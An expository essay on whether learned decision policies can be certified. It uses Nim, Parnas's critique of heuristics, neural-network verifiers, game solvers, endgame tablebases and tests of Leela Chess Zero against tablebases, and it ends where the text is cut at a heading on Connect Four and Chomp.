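# Certifying learned decision policies that lack algorithmic guarantees

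## What separates an algorithm from a heuristic?

A decision policy is a function that picks an action for each state of the system it controls. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position on a game board or the speed and heading of an aircraft. Programmers used to write policies by hand. Many are now produced by machine learning, in which a training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's choices score well on examples or in simulated play. A learned policy can perform very well, but it usually comes without a proof that its choices are right in every state it could meet.

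Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, were developed for hand-written code. Whether they can also certify a learned policy as safe depends on what the proof is about. The distinction between algorithms and heuristics is a useful starting point because learned policies are heuristics for most of the tasks people give them.

### Specifications and guarantees

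Proving a program correct requires a specification, which is a precise account of what the program must do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* cites a similar notion from Turner, who describes a specification as an expression that gives correctness conditions for a program. For example, "return the same numbers in ascending order" is a specification, but "play well" is not one until someone defines what counts as playing well.

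A guaranteed procedure is a program with a proof that it meets its specification on every input the specification covers. A heuristic is a rule or program that often gives a good answer but carries no proof that it always does. When people contrast algorithms with heuristics they nearly always mean guaranteed procedures, although in ordinary usage any finite recipe of exact steps counts as an algorithm, proof or no proof. (This looseness causes trouble later.)

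The word "heuristic" has had roughly the same meaning since the early days of AI. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1957), in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*, described a program that searched for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. They used "heuristic" for a process that might solve a problem but was not guaranteed to.

### An example in Nim

Nim is a game simple enough to show both an algorithm and a heuristic at work. Two players start with several piles of counters and take turns removing one or more from a single pile. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Bouton (1901) gave a strategy for perfect play, with a proof, in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*.

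The method is to write each pile's size in binary, one under another, and to mark each column 1 if it holds an odd number of 1s and 0 if it holds an even number. The row of marks is the binary sum. For piles of 3, 4 and 5:

```
3 = 0 1 1
4 = 1 0 0
5 = 1 0 1
---------
    0 1 0
```

The winning strategy is to leave a binary sum of zero after every move. Bouton first proved that a player who faces a sum of zero cannot leave zero. The player must change exactly one pile, and with the other piles fixed, only that pile's current size makes every column even. The second half of the proof is that a player who faces any other sum can leave zero. At least one pile has a 1 in the leftmost odd column. The player changes that 1 to 0 and sets the digits to its right so that every column is even. The new number is smaller than the old one whatever those digits are, so the move is legal. Every move removes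 counters, so the game must end at the empty table, which has a sum of zero. Only the player who keeps leaving zero can reach it.

From 3, 4 and 5 there are twelve moves, and checking them all takes a minute:

| Counters come from | Piles left, with their binary sum as an ordinary number |
|---|---|
| the pile of 3 | 2, 4, 5 (sum 3); **1, 4, 5 (sum 0)**; 0, 4, 5 (sum 1) |
| the pile of 4 | 3, 3, 5 (sum 5); 3, 2, 5 (sum 4); 3, 1, 5 (sum 7); 3, 0, 5 (sum 6) |
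| the pile of 5 | 3, 4, 4 (sum 3); 3, 4, 3 (sum 4); 3, 4, 2 (sum 5); 3, 4, 1 (sum 6); 3, 4, 0 (sum 7) |

Only one of them wins, which is to take two counters from the pile of 3.

Bouton's method meets the specification "win against every opponent from every position whose binary sum is not zero". No method can meet the specification "always win", because a player who faces a sum of zero loses to a perfect opponent. By Bouton's count, 35 of the 680 possible deals of three non-empty piles with fewer than 16 counters each have a sum of zero, about 5 per cent.

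A plausible rule of thumb, by contrast, is to even up the two largest piles. From 3, 4 and 5, a player following the rule takes one counter from the pile of 5, leaving 3, 4 and 4. A perfect opponent then takes the whole pile of 3, matches each of the first player's removals from one pile of 4 with an equal removal from the other, and takes the last counter. The rule fails in the same way from any three non-empty piles, because two equal piles cancel out in the binary sum and leave a sum equal to the smallest pile, which is never zero.

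The rule would still do respectably against casual players. Facing piles of 3, 4 and 4, the opponent has eleven possible moves, and ten of them are mistakes. If the opponent empties one pile and the other two differ, evening them up is the right move, and the rule wins from there. Someone who tested the rule only against beginners might therefore think it was a good one.

With two unequal piles, evening up is guaranteed to work because it always leaves a sum of zero. When the specification changes to three piles, the same rule loses to perfect play.

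Bouton's paper has an example of the opposite case, where a method stays the same but is later proved correct. In a footnote, Bouton credits Paul E. More with describing to him, in October 1899, the version of Nim in which the player who takes the last counter loses. More's method of play was really the same as Bouton's, but he "could give no proof of his rule". It was a heuristic, though a perfect one, until Bouton's proof made it a guaranteed procedure.

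That other version of the game, in which taking the last counter loses, also shows how a guarantee can stop applying. From piles of 1, 1 and 2, Bouton's method for the ordinary game removes the pile of 2 and leaves 1 and 1. The opponent then takes one counter, and the first player has to take the last one and loses. The right move is to leave 1, 1 and 1. A program proven to play ordinary Nim perfectly would therefore lose here even if its code had no bugs.

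### Parnas's case against heuristic programming

The software engineer David Parnas has argued that heuristics mostly do not belong in products that people rely on. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a column for Communications of the ACM, he recalls an early doctoral thesis that defined a heuristic program as one that "does not always get the right answer". He argues that people can use rules of thumb safely because most of them will ignore a stupid suggestion, whereas computers execute their programs unquestioningly. He therefore thinks a program should control something only if somebody can show that it will behave correctly in any situation that might arise. Its makers should also document where it applies, and a really trustworthy program would warn users when they take it outside that domain.

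Parnas tells several stories from the early years to support this. In one, a thesis described a program that generated parsers, the compiler components that divide a program into its constituents. Robert Floyd, a pioneer of parsing, objected that nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle, and he could prove that it handled fewer than known mathematical techniques did. In another, a 1967 thesis described a program that answered typed questions about drawings. Parnas, who sat on the examining committee, asked to try the program and repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. The supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied, "The system was not designed for antagonistic users."

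The trouble in both stories is that the program made errors and that nobody could say in advance where it would make them. Parnas notes that people who write heuristic programs rarely describe when the output will be incorrect. He adds that a program that almost always works can be dangerous because its users come to depend on it and may not notice a failure.

He does not ban heuristics outright. Parnas's column allows them in two situations:

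- The specification allows several acceptable solutions, and the heuristic selects one of them or settles the order in which to present them.
- The heuristic speeds up a search that will either find a solution or establish that there is none.

Nim has examples of both. From piles of 3, 5 and 7 there are three winning moves, because removing one counter from any pile leaves a binary sum of zero. A programmer could use any hunch to choose among them, such as a guess about which move will most confuse a human opponent, and the win would be just as certain. For the search, take piles of 3, 4 and 5 again. A program could test the twelve moves one at a time by computing the binary sum after each, using "even up the two largest piles" to decide which move to test first. That guess is bad, but it wastes only one test before the search continues and finds the winning move. From 1, 4 and 5, the same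 search would test all ten moves and correctly report that none of them wins. The search is guaranteed to work only if it can run to the end, which is easy with twelve moves but a serious problem in chess.

A year later, in the talk *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Parnas stated the principle more generally, saying that programs should use heuristics only when the correctness of the results does not require the correctness of the heuristic choices. He added that a search heuristic must "not change the result", which seems a little too strict if taken literally. Testing the moves from 3, 5 and 7 in a different order could find a different winning move first. But the program is correct whichever of the three winning moves it plays, so it satisfies the general principle.

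A harder problem for Parnas is that his test needs a specification. For many tasks, such as recognising a tool in a heap, nobody has written one that a proof could use. In such cases, he advises changing the task. He describes a laboratory that tried to build a robot to fetch tools for workers on an assembly line. The workers tossed used tools into a box, and the best computer vision of the time could not find the right one in the pile. Eventually the workers handed each used tool to the robot, which put it in the box and stored its location. This is good engineering where the engineers control the surroundings, but it helps less with a camera on a public road, where the designer cannot control what appears.

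### The claim about performance

Parnas also makes a claim about how well neural networks perform, which is easily confused with his argument about guarantees. In his 2017 column, he grants that networks can do simple tasks but says that several experiments have shown conventional mathematical algorithms outperforming them. He saw no reason to believe that building an artificial brain was a practical way to solve problems.

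As a general statement this has not held up. AlphaZero, a program that trained neural networks by playing against itself, reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go, as Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, recount. Stockfish, a leading chess program of the conventional type, later took on a neural network to evaluate positions. In August 2021 the version with the network, Stockfish 14, had a rating of 3555, against 3375 for the older Stockfish 8. (Other improvements went into the program between those versions, so the network does not deserve credit for the whole gap.)

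A program can beat every opponent it has met without any proof that it will make the right move in the next position. AlphaZero's success therefore counters only Parnas's claim about performance, not his argument about guarantees, which didn't depend on networks being weak.

### Is a neural network not an algorithm too?

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions, and one can write down every step. That makes it an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, so someone might object that the contrast between algorithms and heuristics is confused.

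This is true, but a definite procedure does not necessarily come with a guarantee. "Even up the two largest piles" is also definite, but unlike Bouton's method, it has no proof connecting it to a specification. The useful question about a network is which specifications it provably meets, and there may be some that it does and others that it does not.

For neural networks these specifications usually take a standard form, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) writes as

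$$x \in \mathcal{D}_{in} \implies f(x) \in \mathcal{D}_{out}$$

This means that whenever the input lies in a given set, the output lies in another given set. Two claims about a Nim policy $\pi$ have this form, apart from some differences in notation. $L(s)$ denotes the legal moves in state $s$.

- Legality: in every state $s$ where the game is not over, $\pi(s)$ belongs to $L(s)$.
- Winning: in every state $s$ whose binary sum is not zero, the move $\pi(s)$ leaves a binary sum of zero.

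Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, and its policy meets the legality claim by construction. For each state the policy network assigns a probability to every action. The program then sets the probability of each illegal action to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Provided the code that lists the legal moves is right, the policy cannot make an illegal move. Training has nothing to do with it, and random numbers in place of the trained network would leave the guarantee intact. (Guards, which replace a policy's dangerous actions in physical systems, build on a similar idea, though a list of safe actions is usually much harder to come by than a list of legal ones.)

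Zhou and Riis compared the network's top-ranked move, chosen without search, with the moves that Bouton's theory marks as winning. With five piles, the network did much better than random choice. With seven piles, a game with 645,120 possible positions, its accuracy was almost indistinguishable from random choice. A companion network that estimates who is winning reached 90 per cent accuracy with five piles but only around 50 per cent with seven, the same as coin flips. The seven-pile policy is therefore guaranteed to make legal moves but is a poor heuristic for winning. A few lines of conventional code that compute the binary sum win from every winnable position, so Parnas's claim about performance still holds for this task.

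In Parnas's terms, a network may use a heuristic to choose among legal moves if the specification requires only legal play, since every legal move is then acceptable. If the specification requires a win, most legal moves are unacceptable, and the same network is an untrustworthy program.

### Sound and complete verifiers

The legality guarantee was easy because a few lines of code enforce it. Most claims about a network require proving something about what training produced, and a network contains far too many numbers to do that by hand. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to prove that the property holds.

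*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines the two qualities that matter in a verifier. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that answers "don't know" to every question is sound, and one that answers "proved" to every question is complete in this sense, but neither is useful. A complete verifier should also be sound and, given enough time, always either prove or refute the property.

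Five-pile Nim has only 3,840 positions, so a verifier can prove or disprove the claim that a policy wins by running it on each position and checking the move. A network that reads continuous quantities such as speed and distance has far too many possible inputs for this, so many verifiers use an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones.

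A toy case shows the drawback. Take a program that computes $x - x$ for some $x$ between 0 and 1, and a verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity. The output is always 0, but the verifier can establish only that it lies between −1 and 1. It can therefore prove that the output stays below 2 but not that it stays below 0.5, though both are true. *FAME* (2026) describes the same effect in verifiers for neural networks, whose computed bounds enclose all the actual values. This makes the method sound, but the bounds may be too loose to prove a true property, and the verifier then ends in a "don't know" state.

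A sound but incomplete verifier is guaranteed never to report a false property as proved, but it is only a heuristic for proving every true property. This combination is tolerable for safety work because a "proved" result does not depend on any guess having been right, and a "don't know" result leaves the question open and is not evidence that the policy is dangerous.

However, soundness also depends on how the network is modelled. The proof may assume exact arithmetic, while the machine that runs the network rounds its numbers, so a result that is correct for the analysed network may be wrong for the one in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits this difference with constructions that mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of.

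## How do game programs use guesses without losing a guarantee?

Programs that solve small board games use heuristics in roughly the second way Parnas permits, to speed up a search that can run to the end. In an ordinary game of chess, the search cannot run to the end, so the program needs guesses for a different purpose, and a wrong guess can change the answer.

### Minimax and the evaluation function

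In a game with two players, no chance and no hidden information, every position has a value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. The rules give the values of finished positions. For any other position, a program using the minimax procedure takes the values of the positions one move ahead and keeps the highest if its own side is to move, or the lowest if the opponent is. A program that carries this procedure all the way to finished positions has proved the value of the position it started from.

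*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) calls this hopeless for most chess positions. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* describes the usual workaround. The program looks a limited number of moves ahead, then uses an evaluation function to estimate how good each resulting position is from features such as the pieces left on the board. It then runs minimax on these estimates.

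The result is exact only relative to the program's estimates. Suppose a program looks two moves ahead, finds that its queen can take a pawn and that no reply immediately wins anything back, and reports that it will be a pawn up. If the opponent can trap the queen one move later, the estimate was wrong even though the minimax calculation was correct. The program meets the specification "return the minimax value of these estimates" but not "return the best move in chess".

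Chess programs are designed to avoid the worst of these errors. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish played out unresolved captures and checks before applying its evaluation function, which was accurate only in quiet positions. This improves the estimates, but they can still be wrong.

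### Searching the moves in a better order

Alpha-beta search finds the same value as minimax while skipping positions that cannot affect it. Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has three replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 3, 5 and 8 to the program, and the replies to B lead to 2, 7 and 9. After looking at all the replies to A, the program can count on getting 3. The first reply to B gives 2. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth at most 2 and the program can skip the other two replies. The program plays A after looking at four leaves (the positions where the search stops) instead of six.

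If the program starts with B, it finds that B is worth 2. It then has to check every reply to A, because each one is worth more than 2. In this order, it examines all six leaves and still chooses A.

The saving grows quickly with depth. With 10 moves in every position and a depth of six, minimax visits 1,000,000 leaves, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering visits 1,999. To show that the program can get at least a certain value, it is enough to examine one good move at each of its own three turns and all ten moves at each of the opponent's three turns, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 leaves. Showing that the opponent can hold the program to that value takes another 1,000, with the roles reversed. The two sets have one leaf in common, at the end of the line where both sides play their best moves. For $b$ moves per position and depth $d$, the count is

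$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

Nobody can order the moves perfectly without already knowing the answer, so programs guess the order. A good guess brings the count closer to 1,999 and a terrible one can push it back up to a million, but the value at the top is the same either way.

The guesses can come from machine learning. *Monte Carlo Game Solver* (Cazenave, 2020) describes a program that learns from simulated games which moves tend to win, then uses this to order the moves in an exact alpha-beta solver. In one test, on a 7×3 board of Nogo, a relative of Go in which the first player to capture loses, the solver finished in about 50 seconds, 88 times faster than the best method without the learned ordering.

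All this assumes that alpha-beta itself is correct, which people have proved formally. The search keeps a window between two numbers, α and β. *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (2025) defines a correct result as the true value if that value lies inside the window, and otherwise as only a valid upper or lower bound. Escardó and Oliva accompany *Alpha-Beta Pruning via Monadic Continuations* (2026) with a formalisation in Agda, a program that checks proofs. They also cite a 1961 memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that later became *The Alpha-Beta Heuristic*. That title is misleading if a heuristic is something without a proof, since only the move ordering inside alpha-beta lacks one.

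### Discarding moves

Discarding moves based on a heuristic is much riskier than using it to reorder them. With Nim piles of 3, 4 and 5, first testing the move that evens up the two largest piles wasted only one test. A program that tested only that move would wrongly classify the position as lost.

Strong chess programs routinely skip branches based on guesses that can be wrong. In the Stockfish that Silver and colleagues describe, alpha-beta cuts only branches that are provably worse than another line, but other rules cut branches without such proof. One of them, null-move pruning, assumes that passing would be worse than making the best available move. If the program's position still looks good enough after a pass, it skips the rest of that branch. The assumption is false in zugzwang, where every legal move worsens the position, so the program uses simple tests to guess whether zugzwang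 is likely. With such rules, the search may not even return the exact minimax value of its own estimates.

A game solver can skip unpromising moves and still prove a win if it skips only moves of the player whose win it is trying to prove. If that player can win with fewer options, they can also win with all of them. The solver for small Go boards in *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) follows this rule. If its search finds no win, it reports "unknown" rather than a win for the opponent.

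This makes the pruned search sound but incomplete, which matters in practice. On a board with a single row of twelve points, Kharma and Schintke's pruned searches failed to prove a win for either side. Only the full search found Black's win, which involves Black filling in one of its own eyes (empty points that keep a group of stones alive), a move that is never useful under simpler rules.

### Proof-number search

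Alpha-beta works through one branch at a time, while proof-number search goes to whichever unexamined position seems to bring a proof closest. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Kowalski, Soemers and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard rules for proving that the first player can force a win. On the first player's turn one winning move is enough, but on the opponent's turn every reply must lose for the opponent.

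Each position has a proof number, the smallest number of unexamined positions that would have to turn out to be wins to prove that it is a win. It also has a disproof number, the smallest number that would have to turn out not to be wins to prove that it is not.

| Position | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, first player has won | 0 | ∞ |
| Finished, first player has not won | ∞ | 0 |
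| Unexamined | 1 | 1 |
| First player to move | smallest among the next positions | sum over the next positions |
| Opponent to move | sum over the next positions | smallest among the next positions |

The program chooses which position to examine next by starting at the top of the game tree and following the move with the smallest proof number on the first player's turns and the smallest disproof number on the opponent's turns.

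Suppose the first player can choose A or B. The opponent has three replies to A, all unexamined, and two replies to B. The reply B1 ends the game with a win for the first player, and B2 is unexamined. The proof number of A is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and that of B is 0 + 1 = 1, so the program goes to B. There it follows B2, whose disproof number is 1, because the disproof number of B1 is infinite. The search then runs as follows, with the proof number first in each pair:

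| Step | A | B2 | B | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial tree | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Examine B2: the first player has two answers | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Examine the first answer: the opponent has four replies | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Examine the second answer: the only reply loses at once | 3, 1 | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ |

In the third row, the first answer to B2 gets a proof number of 4, so the program switches to the second answer, which still has a proof number of 1. The finished proof consists of the move B, both replies to it, the second answer to B2 and the one reply to that answer. The proof does not need the seven unexamined positions, three after A and four after the first answer to B2.

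A proof number is only a guess about the work ahead, since an unexamined position that counts as 1 might take a billion more steps to settle. But the starting position's proof number can reach 0 only through finished positions that the first player has won. The guesses therefore affect how long the proof takes and which proof the program finds, but not whether the proof is valid.

### Learned networks inside solvers

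A learned model can improve on counting every unexamined position as 1. Kharma and Schintke fitted a small statistical model to positions their solver had already proved. It uses 14 features, such as the number of stones on each side, to estimate the probability $p$ that the player to move will win. A new position then starts with a proof number of $1 + 64(-\ln p)$ and a disproof number of $1 + 64(-\ln(1-p))$. If $p$ is 0.9, these are about 8 and 148, so the position looks much easier to prove than to disprove.

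The solver prevents these starting numbers from being 0 or infinite, so the model cannot settle a position by itself. Kharma and Schintke point out that any weights would give the same final values. On their test positions, the model reduced the search by a factor of 4.7 compared with equal starting numbers.

In *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) used a neural network in a similar way. They worked on 7×7 Killall-Go, a version of Go in which Black starts with two stones and must capture every white stone to win. A proof that White wins needs an answer to every black move, including terrible ones. Self-play training rarely includes the positions that follow terrible moves, so a network's estimates there can be badly wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore kept training the network while the proof was under way.

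Their system has a manager, a set of workers and a trainer:

- The manager grows the top part of the search tree. Its network does not predict who will win but roughly how many positions a solver would have to search to settle a given one (on a logarithmic scale). If the estimate is low enough, the manager hands the position to a worker.
- A worker is a solver with a limit on its effort. It returns a win, a loss or "unknown".
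- The trainer plays new games from the positions the manager is currently working on and updates the network about every two minutes.

While a worker is solving a position, the manager temporarily marks that position as solved so that it can give other workers different jobs. The mark is a guess, so the proof is sound only if the code always removes it when the worker returns the real result.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 16 three-move openings, chosen with expert advice, and compared it with the same solver using a frozen network. Both ran on nine graphics processors. The frozen version took 1,021,692 seconds, or nearly twelve days, to solve all the openings. The version with continued training took 23.54 per cent of that time and searched 21.69 per cent as many positions. In the opening with the largest gain, the time fell from about 39 hours to about 6. Continued training was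 slightly slower on three of the easier openings, partly because the trainer occupied a processor that the workers could otherwise have used.

In one position from the opening with the largest gain, the frozen network gave one white move a probability of 0.416 and another 0.133. The solver that relied on this network searched 1.63 billion positions, nine-tenths of them after the move rated 0.416. The solver with continued training soon concentrated on the other move and searched only 136 million. Both solvers proved that White wins the opening, so the bad guess made the search from this position about twelve times larger but did not change the result.

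The resulting solution tree has a winning move for White wherever White is to move, and it covers all of Black's possible replies except those the solver can show are irrelevant to White's win. Every branch ends in a win for White under the rules. The proof uses none of the network's estimates, so a reader can check the tree without trusting the network.

Wu and colleagues released the trees for the 16 openings, and *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) reuses some of them as benchmarks. The full 7×7 game remains unsolved, though many Go experts believe White wins.

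### Endgame tablebases

A tablebase lists the correct result of every chess position with at most a given number of pieces. A program builds it backwards from the end of the game. It first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program repeats these two steps until it can mark no new positions, and the remaining positions are draws.

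Once the table exists, a program can play perfectly by looking up each position. Anderson and colleagues contrast this with ordinary chess engines, which can handle any position but mostly offer no absolute guarantee about their moves. Storage limits the table approach, since the seven-piece tablebases that existed by 2016 took up more than a hundred terabytes.

The guarantee also depends on which rules the table covers. Anderson and colleagues mention complications with two rules for draws, one for repeated positions and one for fifty moves without progress. These hardly mattered for their study of human mistakes, but a guarantee of perfect play under tournament rules would have to account for them.

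### What does it mean to solve a game?

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play from the opening position but no strategy. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves this result with reasonable computing resources. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise. Bouton's method is a strong solution of Nim.

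Checkers has been weakly solved, with Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announcing in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. Their proof combined a forward search from the opening with endgame results worked out backwards. According to Wu and colleagues, the playing program Chinook and a proof-number solver together supplied guesses about which positions to pursue. The proof is far too large for a person to read, and later papers such as Takizawa's cite it without mentioning an independent recomputation.

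Takizawa's result for Othello is also a weak solution, and the game is again a draw. He listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images once, and used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the result of each. He then picked 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw. All 2,587 predictions were right. Proving them required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, in a search that covered about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ positions.

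When the result for a position with 36 empty squares differed from its estimate, the program recorded the true value and worked out which other positions it had to solve. Takizawa found that much of the computation went into positions where one side seemed clearly ahead, and concluded that a proof cannot skip them.

The resulting program never loses from the opening position, assuming the computation was correct, but Takizawa does not promise that it will punish an opponent's blunder. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a different limit in programs that play only from a strong solution. They do not distinguish comfortable draws from precarious ones, so they tend to end up in draws where a fallible player would be one small mistake from losing. They still never lose a drawn game, which is all the solution specifies.

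Takizawa accepts that processor or memory faults could have caused errors. Most of the work ran on machines with error-correcting memory, and he published his programs and raw results so that others can recalculate any part, though this doesn't mean that anyone has repeated the whole computation. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) distinguishes a solution artifact, which a program can use to play, from a proof certificate, which a third party can use to verify the solution.

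*Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that a much smaller game, a form of chess on a 5×5 board, is a draw. The proof was produced with the help of an adapted Stockfish, and a person can check all of it. The analysis also found positions that Stockfish's evaluation function misjudged, but these errors did not make the proof wrong.

For Go, the best check so far is to solve a board again with a different program. Randall, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Work Search*, were the first to solve the 5×5 board under positional superko, a rule that forbids recreating any earlier position of the whole board. Estimates of the chance of winning and the size of the proof guided their solver. Kharma and Schintke later solved the same board using different guesses and also found that Black wins every point. They released their solver and tested it by deliberately making it accept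 more than 90,000 faulty results, only one of which changed an answer. But they say that their proofs are not certificates an outsider can check separately, because a proof under superko depends on the history of the game.

Superko also changes some of the results. On a 4×7 board, Black wins by 28 points under the simpler repetition rules that earlier solvers used, but by only 12 under positional superko. The earlier search had solved a slightly different game, so its guarantee doesn't apply under superko, although Kharma and Schintke found no error in it. Bouton's method fails for the same reason when the rules are changed so that the player who takes the last counter loses.

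### When the search has to stop early

A solver that runs out of time can report "unknown", but a program playing against a clock, such as AlphaZero or Stockfish, still has to choose a move.

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree through repeated simulations. In the basic version that Kowalski and colleagues describe, each simulation walks down the tree, adds a new position, plays the game out from there with random or semi-random moves, and passes the result back up. On the way down it picks the move $i$ with the highest

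$$v_i + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_p}{n_i}}$$

where $v_i$ is the average result after that move so far, $n_i$ is how often the search has tried it, $n_p$ is how often the search has visited the current position, and $C$ is a constant. The second term gives rarely tried moves a chance. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

A losing move can have a high average result in simulations. Suppose the opponent has twenty replies to a move, of which nineteen lose for the opponent and one wins. If a win for the program counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the average after one correct result for each reply is (19 − 1)/20 = 0.9, although the minimax value is −1. With more simulations, the search tries the winning reply more often and the average falls. If the search runs out of simulations before the average falls far enough, the program may play the losing move.

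Theorems about this kind of search depend on assumptions. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) shows that, with suitably chosen constants, the search returns the best action in the limit of infinitely many simulations. It also gives a way to calculate how many simulations are enough to make the answer nearly optimal with a stated probability. Both results require an estimate of the smallest gap in value between the best action and its rivals, which nobody has for chess as a whole.

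AlphaZero replaces the random play-outs with a neural network's estimate of the result, and the network's move probabilities also influence which moves the search tries. The search scores a finished game exactly but averages that result with the network's estimates of other positions. With a finite search budget, AlphaZero therefore guarantees a legal move, but not the best one. A variant called MCTS Solver, which Randall and colleagues describe, marks positions as won or lost once the search has proved them. If it proves the starting position, the result is as certain as one from alpha-beta carried to the end of the game.

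Errors spread differently in Stockfish, which uses alpha-beta search. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging lets a network's errors cancel out, whereas alpha-beta can carry the largest error to the top of the tree. They also noted that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had not yet been able to compete with those using faster, handcrafted evaluation functions. Stockfish later succeeded with a learned evaluation, which shows that this difficulty can be overcome. But the network only improves the estimates at the leaves, and a search that stops at those estimates still doesn't prove which move is best.

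The exception is positions that a tablebase covers. The 2016 version of Stockfish could look up the best move in positions with up to six pieces, and sometimes seven, so its play there could come with a guarantee. AlphaZero used no tablebase, so it had to estimate even in endgames whose exact results were already known.

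## Does superhuman play show that a learned policy is correct?

AlphaZero and the programs modelled on it can beat the best human players, but this does not prove that their moves are correct. Their searches usually stop long before they have proved anything about the position on the board. For a few games and endgames, researchers can check a policy's moves against exact solvers and tablebases, which give the right answer in every position.

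### Averages and single positions

A success rate is an average over the positions that came up in a test. Let $d(s)$ be the share of test positions that are state $s$, and let $m(s)$ be 1 if the policy makes a mistake there and 0 if it does not. The measured mistake rate is

$$\sum_s d(s)\,m(s)$$

Correctness is a much stronger claim, because it requires $m(s) = 0$ for every $s$. If a state never came up in the test, $d(s) = 0$, so a mistake there doesn't affect the average.

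The values of $d(s)$ also depend on the opponents. Suppose a program goes wrong in only one kind of position, which ordinary opponents reach in one game in 10,000. Its record against them will look almost perfect, but an opponent who knows how to steer the game there can beat it every time. The strategy of evening up the two largest Nim piles had the same weakness.

### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

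Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's design. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared its moves with tablebases in nine types of endgame with three or four pieces. They tested every distinct position in which the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so they did not penalize slow wins.

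With the stronger of the two networks they tested, the totals were:

| Endgames | Positions | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces | 54,031 | 5 | 0 |
| Four pieces | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 |

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) treats Leela as superhuman at about this level of search. Leela still made a mistake in about one in 29,000 positions with four pieces on the board.

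The three-piece result is more than a good average because Haque and colleagues tried every relevant position, running the program on a single thread to keep its behaviour consistent. For those endgames, this amounts to a proof by enumeration that the program never makes a move that worsens the result. It doesn't prove that Leela wins every won position, because a program can keep a position winning on each move without making progress towards checkmate, until the fifty-move rule turns the game into a draw. Haque and colleagues left the question of how often this happens to future work.

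The network made mistakes more often in rare kinds of position. In endgames with a queen against a rook, only 3.4 per cent of the test positions were draws. The network on its own chose a losing move in about 2 per cent of these draws, but made mistakes in only about 0.15 per cent of the winning positions. This is probably because training games seldom reach such draws, but Haque and colleagues had not yet counted the positions in Leela's training data.

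Search usually repairs the network's errors. Zhou and Riis show a position in which Leela's network alone misjudges a forced mate in two moves, while its search finds the mate in less than a millisecond. But more search can temporarily make the chosen move worse. In one of Haque and colleagues' examples, the network rated a winning pawn move slightly above the alternatives, and searches of up to 1,600 simulations replaced it with a king move that only draws. Leela settled on the winning move again after 2,700 simulations. In another position, Leela needed about 12,000 simulations.

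*Chess AI* (2021) includes a composed puzzle in which Leela had not found the forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions. Its network gave the correct first move a probability of 7.4 per cent and a rival move 15.8 per cent, and 92.5 per cent of the search went to the rival move. One puzzle can't show how common such failures are, but it shows that even a very large search can miss a forced checkmate.

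Mistakes can also occur where a human tester would not look. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested the networks of both programs without search on endgames, including a 1 per cent sample of some five-piece positions. When White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish's network made a mistake in 0.26 per cent of the winning positions. White was already attacking the pawn in 87 per cent of those mistakes, compared with 57.5 per cent of the positions that the network handled correctly. Human players rarely miss the chance to capture the pawn in such positions.

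Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* describes a way to look for errors without knowing the right answer. For example, a position and its mirror image should have the same value, so if Leela evaluates them differently, at least one evaluation is wrong. Passing this kind of check doesn't show that a policy is correct, because two matching evaluations may both be wrong.

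### Connect Four and Chomp

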